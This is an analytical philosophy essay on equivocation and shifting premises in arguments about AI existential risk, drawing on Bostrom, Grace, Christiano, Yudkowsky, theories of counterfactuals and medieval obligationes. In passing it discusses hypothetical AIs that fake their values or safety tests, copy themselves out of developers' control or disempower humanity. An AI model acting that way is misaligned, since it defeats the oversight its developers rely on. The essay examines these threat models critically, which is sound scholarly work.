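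The second step is Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis". Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow. In the first it means general intelligence, since Bostrom defines a superintelligence as exceeding people in "virtually all domains of interest". In the second it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding the means to whatever end one has.

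One attempt to repair the argument uses a single meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If that meaning is general intelligence, the second premise looks doubtful. People think about their goals and sometimes change them for ethical reasons, so a mind that greatly exceeds people in every domain should be able to do that too, and it might give up some goals.

Suppose instead that the intelligence in question is instrumental. Programs already play Go better than any human and threaten nobody, because they evaluate only what happens on the board. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to realise that it runs on electricity and that people can cut the supply. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that could realise this would not also ask whether winning at Go matters. They list thoughts that people worried about AI risk seem to allow an imagined super-Go program, including "I cannot win at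 Go if I am turned off", and thoughts they seem to deny it, such as "Some things are more important than me winning at Go." They can find no principled way to separate the two lists.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the program can consider every thought on both lists but has no reason to act on the ethical ones. He imagines an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and is wondering whether to care about ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips, so it will almost always keep the goal it has.

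Häggström describes an exception, in which an AI does change its goal. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip it can find, but offers to maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the paperclip maker adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal instead. It makes the change for the sake of the paperclips, so even this is instrumental reasoning. Häggström says he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal.

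Cannon also presented the paper to LessWrong readers in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, which interprets the orthogonality thesis as saying that an AI cannot even consider whether a world with more pleasure and less pain is better. A reader replied that the thesis does not say this, because an agent can consider a proposition without being motivated by it.

Another reader suggested imagining a human in the program's position. Suppose you are certain that everyone you love is in a secret prison, that the "people" around you are unconscious simulations, and that the prisoners will go free only if white wins a certain game of Go. You would bribe the other player and gather all the power you could. You would still know what a promise was, but you would break one if keeping it meant losing the game.

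On this reading of the thesis, the AI can have general intelligence at every step, and the argument doesn't equivocate. But it needs the further premise that a mind with excellent moral understanding wouldn't necessarily act on it. Häggström admits that this premise could be false, because there might be an objective morality that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and feel compelled to follow. He calls this possibility the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and concedes that part of his reply is circular, because it assumes that stable goals like paperclip-making are possible. He is sceptical of the Tall Order but gives it some probability, which lowers his estimate of the risk without bringing it to zero. Müller and Cannon also acknowledge that they "could well be wrong somewhere", and they say that a highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage anyway.

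The strength of the argument's claims can also change. A LessWrong reader pointed out that most people worried about AI claim only that a superintelligence *could* be out of control, whereas the first premise is that it *would* be. The reply was that "definitely" was the intended meaning, but that the argument might not need it. The second premise, that an AI could have any goal, has the opposite problem of claiming too little. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes a "switcheroo" in which people defend this theoretical possibility and then treat hostile AI as likely. In the comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a defender of the orthogonality thesis agrees that it doesn't predict which goals a particular training process will produce. Showing that hostile AI is likely therefore requires a separate argument about training.

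### Too clever to stop and too dull to obey

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a cruder charge of inconsistency. He accuses people who worry about AI of imagining a machine smart enough to take over the world but stupid enough to follow an instruction in a ruinous way nobody meant. Müller and Cannon mention the same puzzle as the "singularity paradox" and quote the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy on the fear that superintelligent machines will be "too dumb to possess common sense".

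Some arguments for AI risk do change the capability they assume. Suppose someone argues that an AI that can out-plan every human, if told to end cancer, would kill every cancer patient because it took the order literally. If they mean that the AI misunderstood the order, they are no longer describing the AI they assumed. To out-plan every human, it has to predict what people will do, and it could hardly do that without knowing what they mean by ordinary requests.

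But A can tell the story without any misunderstanding. The planner knows exactly what people meant but acts on a different goal that training has given it. Con artists, similarly, often understand their victims very well. Häggström's own example of single-mindedness is a heroin addict who robs his mother. In this version the planner is equally clever throughout, and its goal explains the disaster.

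Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gives a reason to expect this gap in his 2022 post *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thinks training teaches an AI how the world works more reliably than it teaches a habit such as being nice. Even an AI trained on examples of someone trying to be nice might learn to predict whatever process produced the examples, without becoming nice itself.

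After this answer to Pinker, people who worry about AI risk must explain why developers who can build a machine that understands human wishes would fail to make it act on them. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that the failure has to be large. She discusses Yudkowsky's argument that human values are fragile. If someone left boredom out of an AI's values, for instance, it might decide that the best future was one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that people make this kind of mistake when they write values down from memory, much as a child might draw a face without a nose, whereas systems that learn faces from data almost never leave out the nose.

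She also explains how her comparison could fail. A system might understand its situation and pretend to have the values its developers wanted, in which case its real goals could be almost anything. So understanding doesn't guarantee safety, but people who worry about AI risk can't infer bad goals from an AI's intelligence alone.

### The first critical try

Christiano wrote his post partly in response to Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". His first objection is that Yudkowsky often equivocates between two claims. Christiano accepts the first, that people have to get alignment right on the first "critical" try, meaning the first time that failure would be fatal. He rejects the second, that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then.

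The two claims are about systems of different capability. A critical try involves an AI that could overpower humanity, while earlier tries involve weaker systems, whose failures researchers can survive and study. If A argues that researchers can't learn by trial and error because the first error would kill them, A treats those weaker systems as if they were already lethal.

Christiano's distinction is sound, but it is hard to judge from his post how often Yudkowsky blurs it. Christiano says he mostly states his disagreements without arguing for them, and he doesn't quote a passage where Yudkowsky equivocates. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, a largely hostile reply, complains that Christiano responds to Yudkowsky without first restating Yudkowsky's position.

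Yudkowsky also has a premise that could connect the two claims. The comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* quote him as calling the move from less intelligent to highly intelligent systems "a drastic shift in distribution". He means that a much more capable system would have options unlike any it had in training, so methods that worked on weaker systems might fail on it. He states this premise openly, so people can argue about whether it is true.

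Christiano thinks this claim is probably false, because developers train systems continuously as they become more capable and so never face one enormous jump. The 2026 post agrees, arguing that methods that worked on GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4 as long as developers can handle each smaller step. It accuses Yudkowsky of using a weakly true statement "by sleight of hand" to support a false one.

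One reader replied that danger could appear suddenly even if capability grew smoothly. A series of models might each seem harmless until one, only slightly more capable than the last, faked its safety tests and copied itself out of the company's control. This is a good objection to relying on small steps, since they help only while developers can trust the tests. Earlier experiments could still be useful, because, as Christiano points out, researchers can study this kind of deception in advance.

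Christiano's second objection is that Yudkowsky's scenarios often leave out the weaker AI that would come first. He says Yudkowsky often describes a system that could easily build nanotechnology and overpower everyone, with doom following quickly from a single failure. Christiano thinks this would happen if someone were "magically given" such a system. In reality, he argues, weaker AI would by then have either killed people in "more boring ways" or radically advanced research and development.

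Sceptics carry over facts about today's AI to future AI. Here, someone worried about AI risk carries over a fact about today's world, which is that it contains no other AI nearly as powerful as the one they imagine. If developers build AI gradually, that fact would no longer hold by the time such an AI existed. The worrier can keep it by supposing a very sudden leap in capability, but then has to say so and defend the leap.

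Christiano finds a similar problem in the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself before it can help with alignment. He expects that an AI able to double the pace of AI research could also greatly speed up alignment research. Readers of the 2026 post disagreed about this. One said that current models were much better at software development than at the conceptual work that alignment needs. Another said that automated safety research had produced stronger published results than automated capabilities research. An AI could be good at capabilities research but not at alignment research, so someone worried about AI risk may assume that it will be, but this is an extra assumption beyond the AI being "very intelligent".

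Christiano still thinks there is a good chance that AI will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, perhaps in an abrupt "coup".

### From a useful assistant to a conqueror

Grace examines what she calls the basic case for AI risk and finds that its steps don't all describe the same kind of system. Two of her objections are about changes in what the AI is like or can do.

| Step in the argument | The AI that the step describes |
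|---|---|
| Companies will build AI that pursues goals, because it is useful | A system that reliably gets a job done in familiar conditions |
| Almost any goal would give it a reason to seize resources | A system that takes every effective opportunity to advance its goal |
| It would be smarter than any person | A system somewhat more capable than the best human |
| It could overpower humanity | A system that can outdo a whole society |

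First, the meaning of "goal-directed" changes. In the strong sense, a goal-directed system is a utility maximiser, which scores outcomes in one fixed way and always does whatever scores best. Grace imagines a thermostat of this kind that upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

But a system can pursue a goal in a much weaker sense than maximising it. Grace describes a system made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north", that together keep a house tidy. It never looks for strange new ways to do this, and it has no reason to take over anything. Economic pressure favours AI that gets things done without constant supervision, and weakly goal-directed systems can often do that. If maximisers are as dangerous as people worried about AI risk believe, customers also have a reason to avoid them.

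Another argument worriers give for the strong kind is that a system with inconsistent preferences has a reason to make them consistent, which would push it towards being a maximiser. Grace accepts that some such pressure exists but says nobody has shown how fast it would work or how far it would have to go to cause a disaster. She guesses that current training produces something closer to the bundle of reflexes. But she adds, "But present systems aren't the concern", which avoids the sceptics' usual mistake of judging future AI by today's systems.

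The second change, from outsmarting a person to overpowering humanity, is plainly a premise shift. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can buy drinks from across the ocean because he benefits from other people's accumulated knowledge and a well-coordinated society. Similarly, the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann, and an AI somewhat smarter than him wouldn't have reduced that to an afternoon.

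A could reply that there would be many such AIs working together. This is reasonable, and Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. But A then has to say how much AI there is, because "smarter than any human" could mean AI systems slightly more capable in total than von Neumann, which Grace thinks probably couldn't take over the world, or systems as capable as a million human civilisations, which she thinks probably could.

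An argument that assumes more capable AI also has to account for improvements in what humans can do. Grace notes that an AI agent making art in late 2022 would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of 2022 who used AI tools. If the progress that produces a dangerous system also keeps giving people useful tools, the system's advantage over them may be smaller than a comparison with today's unaided humans suggests.

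Grace presents these as gaps that someone may be able to fill. She concludes that existential risk from AI is "a reasonable concern" but doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

### "AI is different"

*But AI is different*, the June 2026 essay that objected to treating intelligence as a "universal solvent", argues more generally that whenever a sceptic offers a historical comparison, people worried about AI imagine a system so powerful that the comparison no longer holds. Because nobody has specified the system, they can assume it differs from the past in whatever way their argument requires. The essay suggests that this is why well-informed people who share the same facts can put the risk at 1% or at 50%.

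Some of its examples are weaker than others. One sceptical argument is that people have controlled coerced populations for millennia and so could control AI. People worried about AI risk reply that slaves had broadly human goals and limited power, while a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. If the argument was about a superintelligence from the start, the sceptic has already granted the greater capability. The claim that it would also be more alien needs separate support.

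In another example, the sceptic says that the supply of computing hardware limits how fast AI can improve itself. The worrier replies that a system a step above humans would find a way around limits that people think are binding. This reply is much weaker, since being a step cleverer than people doesn't give a system more chips. The worrier can keep imagining cleverer systems, but each one is a new assumption.

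The essay argues that people still can't agree on the causes of past events for which they have full archives, so they should expect to do even worse at predicting an unprecedented technology. A commenter called Luci, which describes itself as an autonomous AI agent and admits to having a stake in the matter, replied that this counts equally against sceptics who are confident that AI resembles earlier technologies. Luci called putting AI in a historical category "as underdetermined" as taking it out of one.

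Luci is right about the confident versions of both claims, but some comparisons have more support than others. Another commenter argued that the history of electricity, television and the internet is weak evidence about whether AI will automate all human mental work. The mechanism by which AI could do this is much clearer than it ever was for those technologies. On that question, someone worried about AI can reject the comparison by pointing to a specific difference, without assuming a more powerful system.

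Grace does the same with a comparison that is harder to dismiss, replacing "AI" with "corporation" in the basic case. Corporations pursue goals, can do things far beyond any individual and don't fully share human values, yet few people expect them to wipe out humanity. A defender of the argument might say that corporations are made of people, or aren't clever or coherent enough. Grace answers that defenders should then include these differences in the original argument, so that others can check whether future AI would differ from corporations in these ways.

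Luci also concluded that wide uncertainty, combined with such unequal stakes, is "the textbook argument for caution". This is close to Roache's reply to Nordmann and has the same limits. Someone still has to estimate, at least roughly, how likely the disaster is and how large the downsides of caution would be.

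## Which facts about today's AI may be carried into a supposition about future AI?

The supposition that an AI can out-plan every human implies little on its own. To conclude that the AI could take control, or that people would stop it, either side has to add other facts, such as facts about power stations, police forces or how companies train their models. Most premise shifts come from adding the wrong facts. Philosophers have argued about how to choose these facts since the 1920s, and their ideas apply just as well to suppositions about AI.

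### Adding the supposition to what you believe

In *General Propositions and Causality*, a 1929 manuscript, the philosopher Frank Ramsey imagined two people arguing over "If p, will q?" when neither knows whether p is true. In a footnote he described them as "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and then arguing about q. Philosophers call this the Ramsey test. To apply it, B adds "an AI can out-plan every human" to everything else B believes, regardless of how likely B thinks such an AI is, and then considers whether the AI could take control.

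Ramsey also explained how people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about a conditional. Someone declines cake because they think it would upset their stomach, and a friend thinks it wouldn't have. Both know that nobody ate the cake and nobody fell ill. Ramsey thought they disagreed because they relied on different general rules about what to expect. Similarly, A may rely on the rule that a good enough planner gets around whoever is in its way, and B on the rule that whoever controls the buildings and the police wins. More reports of chatbots failing won't settle their disagreement, because neither rule is about chatbots.

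The test gets harder when someone is sure that p is false, as B is about any AI that exists now. *A Theory of Conditionals* (Stalnaker, 1968) adds a step for this case. Before considering q, B must adjust other beliefs until they are consistent with p, without giving up p. B can do this in more than one way. Suppose B believes that every AI loses track of a long plan within days. B could keep that belief by giving up the belief that people can plan. If every human forgot a plan within hours, an AI that remembered it for two days would out-plan them all. Consistency alone doesn't rule out this silly way to take A's question.

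### Goodman's circle

Nelson Goodman showed why this problem is hard in his 1947 essay "The Problem of Counterfactual Conditionals". His example is a dry match that nobody struck. Most people would say that it would have lit if someone had struck it. They are relying on other facts, such as that the match was dry and that there was oxygen in the room. But it is also a fact that the match didn't light. Someone who keeps that fact and the oxygen can argue that if someone had struck the match, it would have been wet. The problem is to explain why people should keep the fact that the match was dry and drop the fact that it didn't light, when both are true.

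Goodman answered that people may use only cotenable facts, the ones that would still hold if the supposition were true. If someone had struck the match, it would still have been dry, but it wouldn't have stayed unlit. This is surely right, but "would still hold if" is itself a conditional. If B wants to use the fact that AI needs electricity, B must first ask whether an AI would still need electricity if it could out-plan every human. To answer that, B needs more cotenable facts, and B must check each of those too. Goodman saw that this led to a circle or an infinite regress, and admitted he saw no way to avoid it.

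The circle matters less to A and B than to Goodman, who wanted to define when such conditionals are true. A and B only need some smaller conditionals that they both already accept. For example, they can agree that the planner would need electricity before they agree on whether it could take control.

People do something similar when they read fiction. A reader of a story set in Britain around 1900 uses facts about Britain at that time to fill in much that the author never mentions. Priest, in *Some New Thoughts on Conditionals*, calls the question of which facts to bring in "the importation problem", and thinks that a solution for fiction would also work for conditionals.

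### The nearest world

Stalnaker tried to describe what makes a conditional true without listing the permitted facts one by one. He used possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. In his theory, a function *f* takes the antecedent P and the actual world *w* and returns the world *f*(P, *w*), in which P is true and which otherwise differs as little as possible from *w*. "If P, then Q" is true in *w* exactly when Q is true in *f*(P, *w*). If P is already true in *w*, the function returns *w* itself. So if someone does build A's planner, what happens next will determine whether A's conditional was true.

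Stalnaker required the chosen world to do "the least violence to the correct description and explanation of the actual world". This rules out the world with forgetful humans, because changing one machine departs far less from the actual world than changing eight billion brains.

David Lewis developed a similar theory in his book *Counterfactuals*. He opens it with the claim that kangaroos would topple over if they had no tails (quoted in Arregui 2025, a survey chapter also titled *Counterfactuals*). Lewis meant that they topple over in any situation that resembles ours as much as their having no tails permits. In general, according to *Ordering Semantics*, the consequent must hold at every closest world where the antecedent is true.

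Stalnaker assumed there was always a single closest world, whereas Lewis allowed ties. Suppose the planner obeys in some of the closest worlds that contain one and disobeys in others. Then on Lewis's theory it is false that the planner would obey, and also false that it would disobey. On Stalnaker's theory one of these claims is true, but the facts may not determine which. A and B are not entitled to assert the answer they prefer on either theory.

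Neither theory tells people how to measure closeness. Stalnaker called this the "pragmatic problem" and left it to context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that attempts to use similarity to decide whether particular conditionals are true have drawn intense criticism, and it describes later theories that use causal models or conditional probabilities instead. So A and B have no agreed formula to apply, but they can ask which explanations of the present would still hold if the supposition were true.

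### How the planner came to exist

In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) wrote that when people reason from a supposition, "not just anything we know may be used", because some of it would no longer be true. But they usually feel free to use whatever they know about earlier times. Lewis described a recipe that works for many suppositions about a particular time. History stays as it was until shortly before that time, there is a brief transition, and events then unfold according to the laws of nature. The transition is needed because, for example, a match lying a foot from the matchbox has to be moved to the box before it can be struck.

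A supposition about future AI needs a transition too. Christiano objects to scenarios in which someone is "magically given" an overwhelming system, in effect because they leave the transition out. If developers reach A's planner by small steps, weaker planners will exist first, so A can't assume a world in which there have been none. Lewis didn't think the recipe covered every conditional. It doesn't apply to the supposition that kangaroos have no tails, for example, because that supposition isn't about a particular time.

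People sometimes reason backwards instead, from the supposition to what must have led up to it. In an example Lewis borrowed, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after such a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis accepts this reasoning in conversations that prompt it, but observes that people soon return to assuming the quarrel took place.

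B could similarly argue that no company would release a planner like A's without first learning to control it, so if such a planner were in use, its makers would have solved control and it would be safe. This isn't a premise shift, because the planner is as capable at the end of the argument as at the start. But B has to support the claim about companies and keep to the imagined history in which control was solved. B can't use that history to show that the planner would be safe and then argue that nobody will ever sell one because nobody has a method for controlling such machines.

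Lewis makes the same point about Julius Caesar commanding in the Korean War. One can say that Caesar would have used the atom bomb, or that he would have used catapults, but one can't make both claims together.

### "If it does" and "if it did"

The grammar of a supposition also affects which facts can be carried into it. *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson, 2022) uses a classic pair of examples. If we suppose that Oswald *didn't* shoot Kennedy, we conclude that somebody else did, because Kennedy was certainly shot. If we suppose that Oswald *hadn't* shot Kennedy, we conclude that Kennedy would have left Dallas unharmed. The first supposition is in the indicative mood, where people ask what they would conclude if they learned that it was true. The second is in the subjunctive, where they ask how things would be if it were true, whether or not anyone knew.

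The difference can be large for AI. If the assistant on B's phone *does* out-plan every human, it must have been hiding its ability, because it has done badly on every long task B ever gave it. If it *could* out-plan every human, it would presumably have done well on those tasks and B would have noticed. The indicative case keeps the record of failure and requires an explanation for it, while the subjunctive case changes the record. If A means one and B hears the other, they'll reach opposite conclusions about whether the assistant is deceitful without disagreeing about anything.

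A supposition treated as news can also be evidence about things it doesn't mention. *Against the Ramsey Test* (2004) uses the example of a coin you have never seen. If it lands heads five times in a row, you will suspect that it is biased and expect a sixth head. The paper offers this as an objection to the Ramsey test, but it also illustrates how learning one fact can change other beliefs. Someone who learned in 2035 that a company had built A's planner would learn something about how hard it was to build, and perhaps about how carefully people had built it.

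People can use the subjunctive without believing that the supposition is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sentence beginning "If there had been intensive agriculture in the Pre-Columbian Americas", which someone can use while arguing that there was. So two people can discuss what would follow "if an AI could out-plan every human" even if one expects such an AI within five years and the other expects none.

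### Adding a condition can reverse the answer

In elementary logic, if P guarantees Q, then P together with anything else still guarantees Q. But an everyday conditional can become false when a condition is added. In Stalnaker's example, a match would light if someone struck it, but not if it had soaked in water overnight and someone then struck it. In the nearest world where someone strikes the match, it is dry. Adding the soaking means considering a different world, where the match is wet.

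B may be right that if next year's model is more capable than this year's, people will still be able to switch it off. It doesn't follow that they will still be able to if next year's model is more capable *and out-plans every human*, because the first conditional assumes the most ordinary kind of improvement, which is a small one.

The same thing can happen to A. Perhaps an AI that out-planned every human could take control. If it also had no network access and no money, perhaps it couldn't. If its guards were also devoted to it, perhaps it could. These three conditionals can all be true, so neither speaker refutes the other just by adding a condition. They have to agree on which conditions they are discussing. *But AI is different* complained that worriers answer each obstacle by imagining more intelligence. That complaint is fair when they present the later conditionals as if they followed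 from the first.

Chains of conditionals can fail for the same reason. Stalnaker gives this one about J. Edgar Hoover, the fiercely anti-communist head of the FBI. If Hoover had been born a Russian, he would be a communist. If he were a communist, he would be a traitor. So if he had been born a Russian, he would be a traitor. The premises are plausible and the conclusion isn't, because the second premise is about an American Hoover. Here is a similar chain about AI:

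1. If an AI could out-plan every human, businesses everywhere would run on AI.
2. If businesses everywhere ran on AI, people could still switch it off when it misbehaved.
3. So if an AI could out-plan every human, people could still switch it off when it misbehaved.

Someone might accept the second step while picturing today's software in many offices. This shift in premise is easy to miss because each step is reasonable and the argument uses the word "AI" throughout.

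Philosophers still dispute how to explain these failures. On rival "strict" theories, a conditional covers every relevant possibility in which the antecedent is true, so adding a condition is logically safe. Their defenders say that mentioning the soaked match changes which possibilities are relevant. *How Strong Is a Counterfactual?* (2021) accepts that this saves strict theories from the old examples, but offers a new counterexample that it argues they can't handle. On either view, A and B should recheck the earlier answer whenever someone adds a condition.

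### Staying inside the supposition

A supposition usually lasts for more than one sentence. If A says, "Suppose a company builds this planner. It would make copies of itself. They would be hard to find," then "it" and "they" refer to machines that exist only in the supposition. The later sentences have no "if" of their own, but listeners understand them as continuing the first one, and the word "would" helps to signal this. Linguists call this modal subordination.

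B's remark that chatbots lose track of long tasks is in the present tense, and on its own it is a true or false claim about the actual world. B's mistake is to add, "so it would lose track of the takeover." The word "would" makes this a claim about the supposed future AI, but B bases it on a fact about today's chatbots.

In *A Friendly Amendment to the Standard Analysis of Supposition*, Swanson discusses the usual view that to suppose something is to accept it temporarily, and quotes Stalnaker's observation that a supposition changes the context of a conversation in the same way as a successful assertion, at least while it is in effect. Swanson adds that people must keep what they suppose separate from their awareness of supposing it. For example, someone can suppose both that it is raining and that they don't accept that it is raining, even though supposing rain means accepting it temporarily.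 Likewise, if A asks B to suppose that a planner exists and that nobody, including B, has noticed it, B can't object that A's request made them notice it.

B can accept the supposition for the sake of argument and still disagree. Stalnaker points out that people normally contradict a conditional by keeping the "if" part and denying the rest. Someone who is told "If Kennedy were alive today, we wouldn't be in this Vietnam mess" answers that if he were alive, we would still be in it. B should therefore argue that even if an AI could out-plan every human, it still couldn't take control, and support this with facts that would hold in the case A described.

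### Three kinds of carried-over fact

A supposition about future AI rules out some facts about today's AI, leaves others unchanged, and leaves open whether the rest still hold. For A's planner, the standard examples are that AI loses track of long plans (ruled out), that it needs electricity (unchanged), and that it usually obeys (left open).

The supposition rules out a planner that loses track of long plans. B could give the planner this fault only by supposing that it plans less well, or that humans plan worse than they do, and A asked for neither. More or better evidence about chatbots wouldn't change this. If someone builds the planner in 2035, it will still be true that the chatbots of 2026 lost track of long tasks, but B can't attribute that fault to the planner.

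Computers need electricity however well their software plans, so the supposition doesn't change that need. This assumes that the planner would be a computer program, but A already supposed that by calling it an AI, so B doesn't need to argue for it. But the need for electricity doesn't show that people would cut off the power in time, which depends on how well the planner plans.

Supposing that a machine can out-plan everyone doesn't determine whether it would do as people ask. B therefore needs a bridge premise to argue that the machine would obey because today's assistants usually do. A needs one too, and can't treat disobedience as the default. If A's evidence is that some of today's models deceive their testers, A still needs a reason to think the planner would do the same.

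Stalnaker requires the nearest world to preserve the correct explanation of the actual world as well as its description. This answers B's possible objection that, because the theory of nearest worlds says to change as little as possible, we should keep obedience and everything else the planner doesn't rule out. If today's assistants obey because training has given them a lasting disposition to help, then an obedient planner is the smaller change. But if they obey partly because they couldn't get away with anything else, a planner that could get away with disobeying and still obeyed would have lost one of the causes of its obedience and kept the effect, so it may not be the smaller change. B therefore has to know why assistants obey to know which world is nearer, and a good bridge premise would include that explanation. Theories of conditionals can't settle what counts as good support for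 such a premise, because that is a question about evidence.

Changing the supposition can also move a fact from one kind to another. METR found that models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Whether A's planner would share this weakness is undetermined, because someone could plan brilliantly and still judge philosophy poorly. If A had supposed a superintelligence, which surpasses people in nearly every field, that supposition would exclude the weakness. Even then, obedience would remain undetermined unless A and B accept the moral realism that Häggström considers. A and B therefore need to settle exactly which abilities they have supposed before they sort any facts.

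### A medieval game about granting falsehoods

Logicians in medieval universities studied a formal game in which a player must do what A asked B to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes* describes the most common version, called *positio*. An opponent puts forward a statement, the *positum*, and the respondent agrees to defend it. The positum is usually a statement that everyone knows is false. The opponent then proposes other statements one at a time, and the respondent must grant, deny or doubt each of them without contradicting the positum. The game ends when the opponent says "*cedat tempus*" ("time's up").

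Everyone agreed that the respondent must grant whatever follows from the positum and deny whatever is incompatible with it. If the positum is "the newest AI out-plans every human", the respondent can't then say that it forgets its plans. Statements that the positum doesn't settle, which the logicians called "irrelevant", were harder to handle. The basic rule was to answer them according to the actual facts, so present truths entered the game through these statements.

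Walter Burley, who wrote the standard treatise at Oxford in 1302, made the respondent's earlier answers count as well as the positum. Under his rules, a respondent who has granted an irrelevant truth must also grant anything that follows from it together with the positum. Roger Swyneshed, writing in the early 1330s, thought that only the positum should count.

Under Burley's rules, the opponent can change the respondent's answers by changing the order of the propositions. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes* gives an example in which the positum is that Atlanta is the capital of Pennsylvania. If the opponent first proposes that Atlanta is south of the Mason-Dixon Line, the respondent grants it because it is true, and must then grant that Pennsylvania's capital is south of the line. If the opponent first proposes that Pennsylvania's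 capital is south of the line, the respondent denies it because it is false, and must then deny that Atlanta is south of the line.

The same thing happens with AI. Suppose the positum is "the newest AI out-plans every human" and the opponent proposes two more statements. In reality the first is true, and the second is false because no such planner exists.

| Statement proposed | Burley, in this order | Burley, in reverse order | Swyneshed, in either order |
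|---|---|---|---|
| People can switch off the newest AI | Grant | Deny | Grant |
| People can switch off an AI that out-plans every human | Grant | Deny | Deny |

Under Burley's rules the respondent stays consistent, but his answer to whether people can switch off the planner depends on what the opponent asks first. Swyneshed's respondent gives the same answers in any order, but ends up saying that the newest AI out-plans everyone, that people can switch it off, and that people can't switch off any AI that out-plans everyone. Swyneshed knew that his rules allowed such inconsistency and accepted it. Sceptics who grant the planner and then answer every later question from today's news are answering rather like his respondent.

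More oddly, Burley's rules let the opponent make the respondent grant any falsehood compatible with the positum, as Read (2013) explains in *Obligations, Sophisms and Insolubles*. Suppose the positum is "You are in Rome", and the respondent is not in Rome. The opponent proposes, "You are not in Rome or you are a bishop." The respondent grants this because its first half is true. Together with the positum, it implies that the respondent is a bishop.

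A could use the same trick to show that the planner is plotting murder. B grants that this statement is true today: "Either the newest AI doesn't out-plan every human or it is plotting to kill us all." If we then suppose that the newest AI does out-plan every human, it follows that it is plotting to kill us all. B could likewise prove that the planner is morally perfect. The "either" statement is true only because the supposition is false. Nobody would argue so crudely, but the example shows that a fact can be true now and consistent with a supposition and still be unusable.

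Richard Kilvington, another Oxford logician, objected to the bishop. According to the encyclopedia, he held that the respondent should grant only those falsehoods that would be true if the positum were true. This rule is very close to Goodman's cotenability, which came some six centuries later. It would also give a sensible answer about the switch. B should doubt the statement, whichever order A chooses, because B doesn't know whether people could switch off the newest AI if it out-planned them all.

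Read is less sure that Kilvington was trying to describe counterfactual situations, and thinks he was using the game to prove and disprove puzzling statements. Few later logicians followed Kilvington, and Burley's approach became the usual one by the end of the century.

Historians still argue about what the game was for. Read thinks it was an exercise in practical logic, and cites an anonymous treatise of the 1330s that says the game trains people to remember what they have granted. The treatise compares a good respondent to a liar, who also needs a good memory. Burley also required that "all responses must be for the same instant". If the respondent grants "you are sitting" and then stands up, they must go on granting it. People who argue about AI over several months could use a similar rule, because a model released partway through can make a granted fact false.

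### Putting numbers on the supposition

People often state their views about AI risk as probabilities, and the same mistakes then become errors of arithmetic. Suppose B thinks there is a 0.2 chance that someone builds a highly capable AI by some date. If that happens, B puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.3, and if it doesn't, at 0.001. B's overall probability of catastrophe is then

0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.06 + 0.0008 = 0.0608,

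or about 6%. The method is an old one. Eva and colleagues quote Thomas Bayes, who explained in an essay published in 1763 that the probability of two successive events combines the probability of the first with that of the second "on the supposition the first happens".

B's 0.3 is a conditional forecast and 0.0608 is an overall one, but people can easily mistake one for the other.

| What goes wrong | Resulting overall risk | Size of the error |
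|---|---|---|
| Someone reports B's 0.3 as the overall risk | 0.3 | About 5 times too high |
| B gives 0.0608 as the conditional answer, and someone discounts it again | 0.013 | Almost 5 times too low |
| B answers the conditional question with today's chatbots in mind and says 0.001 | 0.001 | About 60 times too low |

Reporting 0.3 as the overall risk drops the "if", as in Nordmann's examples. The double discount happens when someone asks B, "If capable AI is built, how likely is a catastrophe?" and B, who doubts that anyone will build it, lowers the answer to 0.0608 because of that doubt. The questioner then allows for the same doubt again and gets 0.2 × 0.0608 + 0.8 × 0.001, or about 0.013. So two people could publish 30% and 1.3%, a 23-fold difference, while agreeing on every underlying number. The last row of the table shows the ordinary premise shift, in which B is asked how likely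 a catastrophe is with capable AI and gives the probability without it.

Confusing the conditional risk with the overall risk causes the largest error when the capability seems unlikely. If B put the chance of capable AI at 0.9, the overall risk would be about 0.27, and reporting 0.3 instead would hardly matter. If B put it at 0.02, the overall risk would be about 0.007, and reporting 0.3 would overstate it by a factor of 43. People who doubt that capable AI is coming therefore have the most reason to say which figure they are giving.

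Even a correctly labelled 0.3 is an answer only to the indicative question. B gets it from Bayes's rule by considering only the possibilities in which somebody builds the AI. For subjunctive suppositions, Eva and colleagues describe a different rule, imaging, which Lewis proposed. Imaging moves the probability of each possibility in which nobody builds the AI to the most similar possibility in which somebody does. B gives a probability of 0.8 to nobody building it. Suppose half of that 0.8 is for cases where nobody builds the AI because controlling it proves too hard, and that if someone built it anyway, there would be a catastrophe in those cases but not in the rest. The subjunctive answer is then 0.06 + 0.4 = 0.46, compared with an indicative answer of 0.3.

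Decision theorists disagree about which kind of answer should guide a choice. According to causal decision theory, a government deciding whether to build the AI should use 0.46, because the cases in which people wisely held back are the ones the government's decision could change.

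## When are today's systems evidence about more capable ones?

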